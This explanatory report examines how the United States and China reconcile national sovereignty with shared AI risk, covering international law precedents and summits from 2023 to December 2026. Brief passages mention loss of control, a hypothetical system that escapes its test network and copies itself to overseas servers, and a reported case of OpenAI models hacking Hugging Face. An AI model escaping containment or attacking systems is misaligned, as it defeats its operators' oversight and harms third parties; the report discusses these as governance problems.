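# National sovereignty and shared risk in US-China relations on artificial intelligence

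## What sovereignty and shared risk mean, and what the two governments have agreed

The United States and China build most of the world's frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time. American companies released 50 notable models in 2025 and Chinese companies released 30, according to Stanford AI Index figures cited in Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026). In March 2026 the best American model led the best Chinese one by only 2.7 percent on Arena, which ranks models by users' votes between competing answers. Both governments regard AI as a source of economic and military strength, and each claims the right to develop, protect and regulate its own. Since 2023 both have also said that some of AI's dangers threaten both countries.

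Much of the diplomacy between the United States and China on AI is an attempt to accommodate claims of both national sovereignty and shared risk. The results to early December 2026 are modest: a sentence on nuclear weapons, a dialogue, a channel for reporting AI incidents, and an understanding, described only by the American side, about military decisions. Their value depends partly on what each government means by the terms it uses, and "sovereignty" has the loosest meaning of these.

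### Three senses of sovereignty

In law, sovereignty usually means a state's authority over its own territory, firms and laws, free from outside command. The related principle of sovereign equality, set out in the UN Charter, is that all states have the same legal standing whatever their power. In arguments about AI, officials use "sovereignty" to mean at least three different things and often shift from one meaning to another.

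Sovereignty can mean legal authority at home. A government decides which models companies may offer to its public, what data may leave the country, and whether a laboratory must show a new system to officials before release. Few people dispute this authority in principle, but it also has effects abroad, because a government that controls its own firms controls what they sell to other countries.

A country is independent in chips and models when it can train and run capable systems and no foreign supplier can cut it off. Most states have full legal authority over AI but almost none of this independence. China wants both. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute, writing in DigiChina's *Forum* on the Beijing summit, described Chinese "security hawks" who will accept American chips only as a short-term bridge to a domestic supply. According to Fudan University, Beijing is unlikely to build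 critical computing infrastructure on a supply chain that it considers unstable or insecure.

Sovereignty also means freedom from outside interference. Both governments claim that no foreign government or international body may dictate how a country governs its AI. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, was objecting to international institutions when he wrote in September that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, quotes this remark and his rejection of "a globalist scheme of control". Liu, in *China and the U.S. Agreed to ‘Strategic Stability’ in Beijing*, compared the two governments' accounts of the May summit and found that Foreign Minister Wang Yi tied stable relations to respect for each side's political system and development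 path. Wang's main concern was interference by the United States.

These senses of sovereignty can conflict. When the US government restricts AI chip exports, it exercises legal authority over American companies and reduces China's independence. Each government can then correctly say that it is defending its sovereignty, in its own sense of the word.

### Shared risk

A shared risk is a danger that can harm both countries whoever causes it, and that neither can keep out alone. If one government uses AI to spy on the other, for example, that is not a shared risk, because the victim faces a threat from a rival and the two have no common interest in removing it.

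In January 2026, Jake Sullivan, who was President Biden's national security adviser, listed several candidates for shared risks in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* (Sullivan, 2026). He begins with non-state actors, meaning criminal, terrorist or other groups that act for no government, who might use advanced models for cyberattacks on infrastructure or to design new biological weapons. He adds military systems that set off a conflict neither side intended, automated trading that crashes a market, and, further in the future, a powerful AI system that pursues aims its makers did not give it. The last is a case of loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its operators' intentions in a way they cannot readily stop. All of these fit the definition of shared risk, though not equally well. A terrorist group may prefer to target one country over the other, and a country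 with better-defended banks has less to fear from the same model.

A hypothetical case shows how shared risk conflicts with each sense of sovereignty. Suppose a company in one of the two countries is training a system to find flaws in software, and its engineers discover that the system has broken out of its test network and copied itself to servers overseas. The government has the legal authority to order the company to keep quiet, and may well do so because disclosure would reveal how advanced the company's research is. The other country would then face the problem without warning. If the other government learns of the incident anyway, it will want to examine the logs and the machines, but the host government will see foreign inspectors in a leading laboratory as interference that it is entitled to refuse. If the other government asks for the training to stop, the host would have to give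 up a model that it may want so that it doesn't depend on foreign ones. Keeping the incident secret, refusing inspection and continuing the training are all ordinary uses of sovereignty, but each increases the danger to other countries.

### The no-harm rule

International law already addresses a version of this problem through the no-harm rule, under which a state must take reasonable care that activities under its control do not damage other states. The rule grew out of the Trail Smelter arbitration (1938 and 1941), over fumes from a Canadian smelter that damaged land in the United States; the Corfu Channel case (1949), over mines in Albanian waters that damaged British warships; and the 1972 Stockholm conference on the environment.

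A smelter at Trail, British Columbia, a few miles north of the American border, emitted sulphur dioxide that drifted down the Columbia River valley and damaged crops and timber in Washington State. Canada and the United States signed a convention in 1935 that sent the dispute to a three-member tribunal. In its final award, in March 1941, the tribunal held that no state has the right to use its territory, or permit its use, in a way that causes injury by fumes in another state, if the case is "of serious consequence" and "clear and convincing evidence" establishes the injury. The tribunal let the smelter keep operating, but required instruments and records and set sulphur limits that varied with the weather and the season. Anyone, including the farmers across the border, could use meter readings to check whether the smelter was within its limits.

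In October 1946, two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters in the Corfu Channel, and more than forty sailors died. Britain never proved who had laid the mines, but the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible in April 1949 because nobody could have laid them without Albania's knowledge and Albania had warned no one. The Court described every state's obligation "not to allow knowingly its territory to be used" for acts contrary to the rights of others. A government's control of its territory does not by itself prove that it knew what was happening there, the Court held. But because that control stops the injured state from gathering direct proof, the injured state may rely more freely on inference.

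The Court also found unanimously that Britain had violated Albanian sovereignty. Three weeks after the explosions, the Royal Navy had swept the channel for mines without Albania's consent, partly to secure them as evidence. Albania's duty to warn its neighbours did not give Britain the right to enter uninvited to collect that evidence.

Principle 21 of the Stockholm Declaration, adopted by governments at the UN Conference on the Human Environment in June 1972, joins a right and a duty in a single sentence. It recognises states' "sovereign right to exploit their own resources pursuant to their own environmental policies" and their responsibility to ensure that activities "within their jurisdiction or control" do not damage the environment of other states or of areas beyond any state's jurisdiction. The Declaration was not a treaty, but the International Court of Justice said in 1996 that this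 general obligation had become part of international environmental law. The Court has since treated it as an obligation of diligence, which makes a state responsible for carelessness but not for every accident.

The no-harm rule is a value-based principle, meaning that the parties justify it by what they say ought to be respected, not by a trade of specific favours. It is attractive for AI because it leaves each government free to build and regulate, while making the neighbour's safety part of what that freedom means. Governments have already taken a step in this direction for computer networks. In 2015 a UN group of governmental experts, with American and Chinese members, endorsed a voluntary norm that states should not knowingly allow others to use their territory for wrongful acts by means of information technology, wording close to that of the Corfu Channel judgment.

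The no-harm rule is much weaker where AI is most worrying. The Trail tribunal could order limits because Canada had agreed to arbitrate, the fumes were measurable, and the damage had already happened. A government worried about a rival's next model has no tribunal with jurisdiction, no agreed way to measure the danger, and usually no injury to point to yet. "Reasonable care" also presupposes some settled practice to compare with, and AI developers do not agree on what adequate care is. The rule may well be the best starting point in existing law for defining what each side owes the other, but the two governments would have to make their own arrangements for getting either side to comply.

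### First steps, 2023 and 2024

The Bletchley Declaration was the first text on AI danger that both the United States and China accepted. Twenty-eight countries and the European Union agreed to it in November 2023, at an AI safety summit that Britain hosted at Bletchley Park. They recognised that the most advanced models had the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and that many of the risks were international by nature. They also accepted that countries might classify risks according to their own circumstances and laws, which left room for national control. The Declaration contains no procedure for addressing the risks. On the summit's second day, a smaller group of governments, without China, agreed on a plan for testing models before release.

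Later that month Biden and Xi Jinping met near San Francisco and agreed to hold government talks on AI, which took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Fudan University calls the exchange in-depth, professional and constructive. Sullivan, whose government took part, says it produced no significant results but identified critical areas of risk that needed more work. The two sides issued no joint text, and each gave a different main grievance in its own account. The White House said it had raised the misuse of AI, including by China. In its account, China protested against American restrictions on its AI industry and supported the United Nations as the main forum for governing the technology.

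In Lima, on 16 November 2024, the presidents agreed on one substantive sentence, which affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Both governments included the point in their own accounts of the meeting, which makes it the firmest bilateral statement on AI to date. Sullivan reports that it took more than a year to negotiate, partly because Russia had opposed similar language elsewhere and Beijing was reluctant to take a different position from Moscow. He has an interest in presenting the result as an achievement, but a year of bargaining over a sentence that hardly anyone would oppose shows how slowly this kind of agreement comes. The sentence covers only the decision to use the weapons, not AI in the early-warning and intelligence systems that would inform that decision, and it gives neither government a way to verify that the other is keeping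 its promise.

A second round of the Geneva talks never took place. Fudan University records that the two governments did not put it on the agenda after the second Trump administration took office, and that the talks remained stalled through 2025. Experts from both countries have also taken part in unofficial dialogue, known as Track 2, in which nobody represents a government. Sullivan considers such talks valuable but no substitute for official ones.

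### Beijing, May 2026

Trump's state visit to Beijing, from 13 to 15 May 2026, restarted the official dialogue on AI. Before the visit, Fudan University's *Prospects for the AI agenda at the 2026 China-US summit in Beijing* (2026) had framed the test as whether the two sides could move from a "procedural breakthrough" to practical cooperation. On the written evidence, they achieved only the procedural breakthrough.

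Of the two governments, only China's has put the agreement to hold a dialogue on AI in writing. On 19 May its spokesman Guo Jiakun said that the two heads of state had "agreed to launch government-to-government dialogue on AI", according to the transcript that China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published. He added that the two countries, as leading AI powers, needed to work together on developing and governing the technology. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the visit covers Boeing aircraft, soybeans, beef, rare earths, Iran, North Korea and two new boards for trade and investment, but does not mention AI.

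The American account came from interviews and was more specific and more competitive. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads for Washington on economic relations with China, told CNBC during the summit that the two sides would set up a "protocol" on best practices to "make sure non-state actors don't get a hold of these models". The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* reports that he also said he did not think the talks would be happening if China were ahead, and that the United States would put "U.S. values" into the rules and "roll those out to the world". On the flight home, Trump spoke more loosely of "possibly working together for guardrails".

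Guo's statement confirmed only part of what Bessent had said, although Malay Mail (2026) presented it as confirmation. Guo said that there would be a dialogue, but he did not mention the protocol, the focus on non-state actors, or the spread of American values. A Chinese spokesman would be very unlikely to endorse the last of these, since Beijing regards a common rulebook carrying one side's values as interference. This fits Liu's comparison of the summit as a whole, in which Washington advertised deals while Beijing advertised a doctrine.

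### Washington, September 2026

By the autumn the American vocabulary had changed. Curi and Caputo (2026) reported in *Scoop* on 16 September that Bessent said the United States was open to discussing "shared risks" with China. A few days later he met Chinese officials for trade talks, and afterwards he called the meeting "very successful", according to CNA's *US Treasury chief says meeting with China on trade, AI 'very successful'* (2026).

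China's Ministry of Commerce announced on 24 September that the two sides had used that round of talks, their eighth on economic and trade matters, to hold their "first dialogue" on AI (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). That description leaves out the earlier Geneva meeting, which was about AI, unless the ministry meant only the first dialogue under the trade mechanism. The September talks were a trade negotiation that included AI. Bessent said that the two countries had extended their trade truce by two months beyond 10 November, which takes it to about 10 January 2027. If AI talks remain part of the trade negotiations, a quarrel over tariffs could interrupt them.

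Xi's visit to Washington ended on Friday 25 September, and the White House published its *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the visit late that night. This time the fact sheet covered AI, which the Trump administration had begun that month to call "super intelligence", or SI. According to Stan, the text announced a dialogue between the two countries on super intelligence, in which officials would discuss the technology's "risks and benefits". They were to hold the next exchange by November 2026. The countries also agreed on a bilateral channel, here called the incident channel, through which they are to tell each other about serious AI incidents.

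The Chinese Foreign Ministry's written account, as summarised by Mint, matches the US account in substance. The ministry announced an eight-point consensus that includes a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next round in November, and a communication channel for AI-related incidents. Neither government had put this much about AI in writing in May.

The two governments differ on what to call the technology. The White House wrote that both leaders had agreed to call it super intelligence, and Trump said on social media that Xi "seemed to like" the term. The Chinese ministry, when asked, said only that it "attaches importance" to the American position and "respects the US side's wording", and that all parties could discuss the matter and seek consensus. This reply was polite but did not express agreement. The disagreement is small, but it shows that an American fact sheet can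 present as joint something the Chinese side treats as an American preference, which is a reason for caution about later claims of what Xi accepted.

Neither account makes clear what the channel is for. Stan writes that before the summit, American negotiators had proposed an alert system for AI incidents that count as national security threats. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, points out that it remained unclear which incidents would qualify and what each side would have to tell the other. Unless the two governments agree on which incidents require a warning, each will decide whether to report its own, including those it has reason to hide.

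The two governments also hoped for different things from the dialogue. The American announcement came with Kratsios's warning against global governance. By 28 September, Beijing was calling the dialogue an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026).

### Bessent's speech and the Shenzhen meeting

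On 10 November, Bessent gave the fullest American description of the dialogue so far, in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations. According to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik International, he said the United States had established the new dialogue at Trump's direction. He expected the two sides to compare their methods of "evaluating and testing advanced models before their release" and to share ways of keeping people in charge of the technology. Sputnik paraphrases the purpose as protecting both states from risks and preventing misunderstandings between them. Mint's *US-China AI Dialogue*, a short summary of the speech, adds that he insisted fundamental differences remain.

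Testing before release is the most concrete item that either government has named for the agenda, and it goes beyond the "risks and benefits" of the September texts. But it is an American expectation, and the Chinese accounts of September and of the Shenzhen meeting that followed contain no matching commitment. According to Sputnik's paraphrase, Bessent said that the two countries "are establishing" the incident channel. If the paraphrase keeps his tense, the channel was apparently still unfinished six weeks after the summit.

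Trump and Xi met for the third time that year on 19 November, in Shenzhen, where China was hosting the summit of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC). In the Chinese account, which Global Times (2026) takes from the state news agency Xinhua, Xi said the two countries should strengthen communication and coordination to guard against the safety risks of AI, and should ensure that AI always remains under human control. The account contains nothing specific on military use and reports no remarks by Trump on AI.

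The next day Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed on something more definite, which he described in two ways. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports both. In one, "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", and AI should have no autonomy in major military actions. In the other, "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The phrase "any military decisions" is much broader, since it would include a drone choosing a target or a missile-defence system firing at an incoming warhead, when a human may have only seconds to act. A rule limited to launching major operations would not restrict either, and would prohibit little that any general staff is known to want.

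VOA reported that no written statement issued after the talks includes the agreement. Xi's remark about human control is compatible with what Bessent described, and may be the Chinese account of the same conversation. But Xi was speaking of AI in general, and his wish that it stay under human control does not commit the People's Liberation Army to running its operations in any particular way.

The Shenzhen understanding is wider in scope than the Lima sentence but weaker in almost every other way. Lima covered a single decision, used the word "control", and appeared in both governments' accounts. By Bessent's account, Shenzhen covers military decisions in general and requires only that a human be "involved". An officer who approved a machine's recommendation in two seconds would meet that requirement. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that without clear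 limits on which decisions humans must make, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on what the machine recommends.

Another claim from Shenzhen has even less support. Trump told Fox News that he and Xi both want regulations on AI, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. Yet VOA also quotes Trump as declaring that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation". The two statements are consistent if he meant that each country should regulate AI at home, but the Chinese account does not clarify this. The meeting also took place in a mixed atmosphere. Three days earlier, the US Commerce Department had tightened its rules on Chinese access to advanced chips, and two Chinese ministries had objected.

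### The November session and the G20 in Miami

It is unclear whether the exchange due by November took place. Neither government appears to have announced a session of the dialogue between the September trade talks and early December. In Xinhua's account of Shenzhen, as reported by Global Times, Xi calls for more communication on AI, but the account mentions no recent or imminent session. According to reports of his CNBC interview, Bessent spoke of the presidents' agreement but not of a meeting of officials. The two sides may have met quietly, they may count the leaders' conversation as the exchange, or the date may have slipped. A missed date would not end a dialogue two months old, but the November meeting was the only deadline in the September texts on AI, and so the only part of them that an outsider could easily check.

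Trump and Xi's next occasion to meet is the summit of the G20, the group of major economies, on 14 and 15 December at Trump's golf resort in Miami. Mint reported that in September both leaders planned to attend the gatherings the other was hosting. As early as the summer, sources had described Miami as a setting for another Trump-Xi meeting, according to *G20 summit in Miami perfect ‘backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting’* (Patrick, 2026). On 4 December Trump said that he expected China to be represented, as Sputnik Türkiye's *Trump* (2026) worded it. This leaves open whether Xi himself will attend.

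The summit is an unlikely place for new AI commitments. Washington has cut the agenda to a few economic priorities and has not invited the heads of the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank, according to Cotidianul's *SUA nu îi invită pe șefii FMI și Băncii Mondiale* (2026), which cites Reuters. A White House official said that the United States would press the other G20 members not to establish new AI oversight bodies, according to Stan (2026), in *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern*. Anything that Washington and Beijing add to the record in Miami will therefore probably come from a conversation between the two and reach the public, as in Shenzhen, through what each side chooses to report.

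## The view that national control and technological lead come first

Since 2025, the Trump administration has held that the United States should stay ahead in AI, keep control of decisions about American systems, and make only agreements with China that preserve both its lead and its control. Washington's pressure on the G20 not to create AI oversight bodies follows from this position. Some American analysts share this view but would apply it more strictly.

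Proponents of this view argue that AI will largely decide how powerful a country is, and that the country that leads can defend itself and set the standards that others adopt. They also argue that nobody can check whether a rival is keeping a promise to hold back, so a binding limit restricts an honest government more than a dishonest one. They conclude that the United States should refuse such limits, even where the dangers are real.

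### The value of a lead

The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) is the fullest official statement of why the lead matters. Its signatories, Kratsios, Secretary of State Marco Rubio, and David Sacks, Trump's special adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, wrote that the country is in a race for "global dominance" and that "whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global AI standards" and reap economic and military benefits. An ecosystem means chips, models and applications, and the firms and governments that build on them. A ministry that has built its software on American models will tend to buy from American suppliers again, and its engineers will work to American technical standards. The revenue helps pay for the next generation of models, which supports the American lead in capability.

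The signatories compare the contest to the space race. The race to the Moon ended with a landing, but they name no event that would end an AI race. Trump also did not define winning when he told reporters on 20 November that "whoever wins SI wins", a remark Frudd (2026) quotes in *Bessent*. Without a defined end to the race, the reasons for refusing limits apply indefinitely.

Bessent puts more weight on defence. He told CNBC the same day that attacks using AI come from Chinese models, and that the best protection is for American laboratories "to continue at the frontier". This is plausible, because a model that is better at finding software flaws can find them in American banks and power grids before an attacker with a weaker model does, and engineers can then repair them. The Action Plan's security chapter, in AGORA's copy, *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), adds that the lead gives early warning.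 Because America is ahead, the risks in its models are "likely to be a preview" of what its adversaries will soon have. If government testers find that a new American model can help someone design a pathogen, they know what to prepare for when a rival catches up.

Supporters of this view still want foreign partners. *Remarks by Director Kratsios at the APEC Digital and AI Ministerial Meeting* (Kratsios, 2025) describes the goal as remaining the leader and becoming "the global partner of choice". ANI's *Trump Opposes Global Superintelligence Regulations at APEC Meeting* reports that the United States and nine partners, including India, Japan and Britain, signed a declaration on protecting sensitive technologies and supply chains on 15 November 2026, four days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen. They signed it at a meeting of Pax Silica, an American-led group concerned with AI supply chains.

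### Sovereignty without global governance

Kratsios told the UN Security Council on 24 September 2025, "We totally reject all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control", according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*. He repeated the rejection in New Delhi five months later, according to AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026).

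Besides objecting that rules are expensive, he argued that broad over-regulation encourages centralisation and increases the danger that people will use AI "for tyranny and conquest", according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2025). He contrasted this with the freedom of citizens, the prudence of statesmen and "the independence and sovereignty of nations". On this view, a body strong enough to control AI everywhere would hold dangerous power, and authoritarian governments would have a say in running it. The Action Plan complains, for example, that Chinese companies have tried to shape international standards for facial recognition and surveillance.

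Trump was blunter at the APEC summit in Shenzhen, where he said the United States opposes "anything to control or stifle SI, and we won't allow that to happen", according to News' *US opposes ‘globalist regulation’ of AI, Trump tells APEC summit in China* (2026). He was objecting to who would manage the technology. In the same speech he called it "almost completely good" but said that it had "some bad elements" to be managed very carefully.

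In the Security Council speech, Kratsios also used "sovereign" in a different sense. He offered to help allies and trade partners build "their own sovereign AI ecosystems with secure American technology". A country that accepts would gain its own data centres and services but not independence, because Washington could still cut off its chips and updates. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, notes in *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals About Global Power* that the executive order behind the export programme aims at continued American dominance.

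### Promises that nobody can check

On Fox News in September 2026, shortly before Xi's visit to Washington, Sacks said that China had "already rejected" slowing down. He argued that the Cold War was not a useful precedent because nobody could tell whether Beijing was honouring a commitment on AI. The Associated Press' *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026) quotes him as saying, "In this case, we don't have trust and we can't verify". He said that accepting limits anyway would "hand the whole ball game to China".

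An equal limit on AI training would constrain the more open country more. If both governments promised to train no model above a certain size for a year, and both kept the promise, the American lead would stay roughly where it was. If China secretly broke it, China would gain a year. If the United States tried the same, an employee, a journalist or a congressional committee might well expose it.

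In *Xi Comes to Washington*, Andrew Harding (2026) of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, applies the same caution to summits. He advises officials to doubt that any guardrail they cannot verify or enforce will constrain China, and to reject any deal that weakens existing technology controls. His evidence is that by September, China's promised soybean purchases had only recently picked up, and the Boeing sale announced in May was reportedly falling apart. If China is slow to keep promises that are this easy to check, a promise about secret research deserves even less trust. But China's reported reason for the trouble with the Boeing sale was fear of depending on American support that Washington could later restrict, which is a worry about sovereignty and not simply bad faith.

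The year-long promise in the example fails only if a government gains by cheating, as it does when cheating brings a better weapon or a larger market. But a government that secretly trains a system it cannot control also endangers itself, so it has its own reason to stop if it takes that danger seriously. Whether the promise holds therefore depends heavily on how likely officials think a catastrophe is. Kratsios told the Security Council that "so-called existential risk" was one of several "ideological fixations" that stood in the way of progress, and CSIS connects the administration's stance on global governance with this scepticism. Officials who think a catastrophe unlikely will see little in a limit except its disadvantages. Those who think it more likely could share all of Sacks's doubts about China and still want a limit, because even one that is only partly kept would be safer than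 none.

The Action Plan is more cautious than Kratsios's speech. It acknowledges that the inner workings of frontier systems are "poorly understood" and that engineers often cannot explain why a model produced a given output. It recommends research on controlling such systems, but as a national programme, chiefly so that the United States can use AI in defence and other work where lives are at stake.

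### Where warning ends and restraint begins

Roytburg (2026) reports in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that the officials who reject global governance also proposed the incident channel. In the same week, Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejects any "globalist scheme" to control AI. Bessent has also sought talks on non-state actors and testing models before release.

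These positions are compatible if national control means keeping the power to decide what happens next. If a model escaped from an American laboratory, a duty to warn would require Washington to tell Beijing, but not to hand over the logs, admit inspectors or end the training run. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American developer Anthropic, proposed to the Security Council that governments start with small agreements such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, then build systems to verify each other's commitments, and then a global alert system. Washington started with a two-country version of the alert system, which leaves it more decisions than the other two steps would.

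The Shenzhen understanding on military decisions is harder to reconcile with this view, because it is a restraint, however loose. Bessent said that keeping a human involved in major operations has "nothing to do with competition". He told CNBC that the issue had "two very different" components, one of them the race, in which "we must stay ahead". TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. The understanding therefore fails the test that Sacks applied to a slowdown. The administration can consistently accept it only if it would keep humans in charge anyway and loses nothing by promising to. The administration has not held back from military AI in general. Secretary of War Pete Hegseth announced plans on 30 September for an Autonomous Warfare Command, according to Frudd.

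The administration accepts some binding rules. The Action Plan would require institutions that receive federal research money to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders and customers. It would enforce this requirement "rather than relying on voluntary attestation", and would press allies to adopt similar rules. It would also use tariffs against partners that undercut American export controls. After Shenzhen, Trump told Fox News he was open to "reasonable" regulation, though "not if it's going to destroy trillions of dollars of value".

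The administration will exchange warnings, compare methods, and state intentions that do not slow American companies. It will also write binding rules at home and press its allies to follow them. But it refuses any outside authority over American AI and any agreement with China that limits how fast or how far American laboratories may go.

### Accidents, theft and open release

A lead over China does not protect the United States from failures in American laboratories. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI models hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts openly released AI models. Bessent nevertheless said in November that "any SI-based attack that you see comes from these, the Chinese models". On the public evidence, that is wrong, and the error matters because his argument that the United States can defend itself by staying ahead assumes that attacks come from China. Leading laboratories also run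 new systems before anyone has seen how they behave, so the leader encounters new kinds of accident first.

The attack also raises a doubt about who benefits from a lead. Clement Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, told the Security Council that safeguards in closed American models had blocked his team when it turned to them for help. The team defended itself with an open model from China instead. This is only one case, and Delangue's business depends on open models, but it shows that a country can have the best defensive tools while the victim of an attack cannot use them.

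Supporters of the lead answer that accidents call for better engineering and law at home. The Action Plan covers research on AI control, government testing and plans for responding when AI systems fail. Trump summarized this position in a post on the morning of his September summit with Xi: "Our guardrail is the DOJ!", meaning the Department of Justice. Domestic measures may well be the quickest way to make American laboratories safer. But prosecutors in Washington have no authority over a Chinese laboratory, and the same kind of accident there could reach American networks.

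Copying also weakens the argument. The United States accuses China of "aggressive, malicious" efforts to extract capabilities from American systems. A company can do this by asking a stronger model a very large number of questions and training its own model on the answers. The better the American model, the more there is to gain by copying it, so part of every American advance may pass to China. The administration's response is tighter protection to prevent adversaries from "free-riding on our innovation and investment", as the Action Plan puts it. Developing new models quickly also helps, because a copy is always somewhat out of date, but criminals may not need the newest model.

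Open release is the harder problem, because anyone can download and modify a published model, and a country cannot recall it, however large its lead later becomes. Bessent wants to keep advanced models from non-state actors, but in September he also said that the United States needs more open models to counter China's. The Action Plan credits open models with "geostrategic value" and leaves the decision to release one largely to the developer. It argues that businesses and researchers will use open models in any case, and that it is better for the world to build on American ones. This argument about influence is sound, but it does not address the risk of a terrorist group gaining a dangerous capability, since the group could use an American model as easily as a Chinese one.

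### Whether refusal invites refusal

Each government cites the other's position as a reason for its own. Sacks argued that China had rejected a slowdown. Trump wrote on 24 September that he wanted to leave super intelligence "exactly where it is" and that this was "China's position also". Yuyuantantian, a social media account linked to Chinese state media, said that substantive talks could begin only after Washington showed that safety rules were equally effective for its own companies.

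American refusal therefore gives Beijing at least a pretext, but there is less evidence that it changes what Chinese laboratories do. At the White House on the day of Trump's post, Xi called for AI to remain under human control. Roytburg observes that this let Beijing present itself as the responsible party. In July China had also launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization with 29 founding members. Beijing gains diplomatically from an American refusal without slowing its own companies. Axios (2025) also warned that after an AI disaster, the United States might be outside any global agreement on how to respond.

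Supporters of this view reply that China would race whatever Washington said, and that offering restraint in advance would give China a benefit for nothing in return. They can point to the Chinese reaction to Amodei's September essay, which called for slower AI development on safety grounds and for cooperation with China, while also urging Washington to keep its restrictions on advanced chips. China's Foreign Ministry complained of "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition", and the state-run Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook". But because Amodei tied the slowdown to measures against China, the reaction does not show how Beijing would receive an offer without them.

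Amodei's position also shows that someone can value the lead and still want limits. Sam Altman, who heads OpenAI, told the Security Council that his company had slowed its own development before and would do so again. If the United States is leading "by a lot", as Trump says, it could pause briefly without losing its lead. If the gap is as narrow as the Arena ranking suggested in March, a pause is riskier, but the lead also provides little protection. The administration can answer that the lead in chips is much larger than the lead in models and will matter more with time. That would be a reason for patience about the race, but its officials do not usually talk about it that way.

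Bessent suggested in May that the AI talks depended on the American lead, which would make the lead useful for more than protection. Chinese officials' fears offer some support for this. In September Chen Yixin, who heads the Ministry of State Security, warned that others could use Anthropic's and OpenAI's models against China's critical infrastructure, and a government worried about a rival's systems has good reason to ask about them. If that is why Beijing talks, its interest may fade as the gap closes. Harding cites an estimate that the United States has 24 to 36 months to prepare for a Chinese AI industry no longer short of computing power. He treats this as a reason to keep every chip control in place, but it is equally a reason for Washington to settle, while it is still ahead, any terms it will want once China has caught up.

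## The view that states should govern AI as sovereign equals

Chinese officials argue that every state may choose its own path and rules for AI, and that no technological lead, however large, entitles a country to set terms for others. They also say that AI must stay under human control and that common rules should be made at the United Nations. They have repeated these claims since October 2023 with little change.

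The claims appeal to many governments that have no frontier AI laboratory. These governments will live with the effects of AI but have no authority over the companies that build it, and they have reason to fear rules written by the United States and China, which do have that authority.

### The initiative of 2023 and the plan of 2025

Xi announced the main text at a forum in Beijing on 18 October 2023, the day after Washington tightened its export controls on AI chips. China's ambassador to the United Nations sent it to the Secretary-General within a week (United Nations, *Letter dated 23 October 2023 from the Permanent Representative of China*, 2023).

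The *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), issued by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, gives all countries equal rights to develop and use AI, "regardless of their size, strength, or social system". In Chinese diplomacy "social system" includes rule by a communist party, so under this clause a country need not be democratic to be trusted with the technology. Under the initiative, AI suppliers must respect the sovereignty of the countries they sell to and "strictly abide by their laws". China also opposes the use of AI for "intervening in other countries' internal affairs, social systems and social order".

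The clause on dominance is plainly aimed at the United States, though it names no country. In it, Beijing opposes "drawing ideological lines or forming exclusive groups" to hold back other countries' AI, and disrupting supply chains through "technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures". These objections go beyond sovereign equality, because equal legal standing does not normally give one state a right to buy what another does not want to sell.

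Beijing has a better case where Washington's controls extend to what companies in other countries can sell to China. In 2019, under American pressure, the Dutch government withheld the licence that the Dutch company ASML needed to sell its most advanced chipmaking machines to China. Asia Times describes the United States as having barred the sales.

The Initiative calls on developers to "ensure that AI always remains under human control" and to build systems that people can review, monitor and trace. For military AI it asks only for "a prudent and responsible attitude", especially from major countries. It ends by supporting UN discussions to "establish an international institution to govern AI", which is more than the present American administration would accept.

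Premier Li Qiang presented the Global AI Governance Action Plan in Shanghai on 26 July 2025. The plan keeps respect for national sovereignty as a principle, but most of its thirteen points concern practical work on computing infrastructure, data, energy use, technical standards and help for developing countries. In the same speech, Li warned of an AI "monopoly", according to Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance*, and proposed a new international organisation.

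### Development and security

In the Initiative, Beijing asks all countries to "put equal emphasis on development and security". The Chinese word for security, *anquan*, also means safety, so it covers both a model's accidental failures and an enemy's use of a model against the country. Because the two goals rank equally, a safety measure that slows development needs a strong justification. On this view, denying another country the technology also injures that country, even when the government denying it is acting for its own security.

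Xi made this argument at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, where he warned against "overstretching the national security concept" in AI. The Business Times' *The real purpose of Waico, China's AI club* interprets this as a rebuke of American policy. According to InfoCom's *Συμφωνία 29 χωρών για νέο οργανισμό διεθνούς συνεργασίας στην AI* (2026), he also opposed placing one country's security above that of others, and offered developing countries 5,000 places in AI training and seminars. His doctrine treats such training as a matter of security as much as development.

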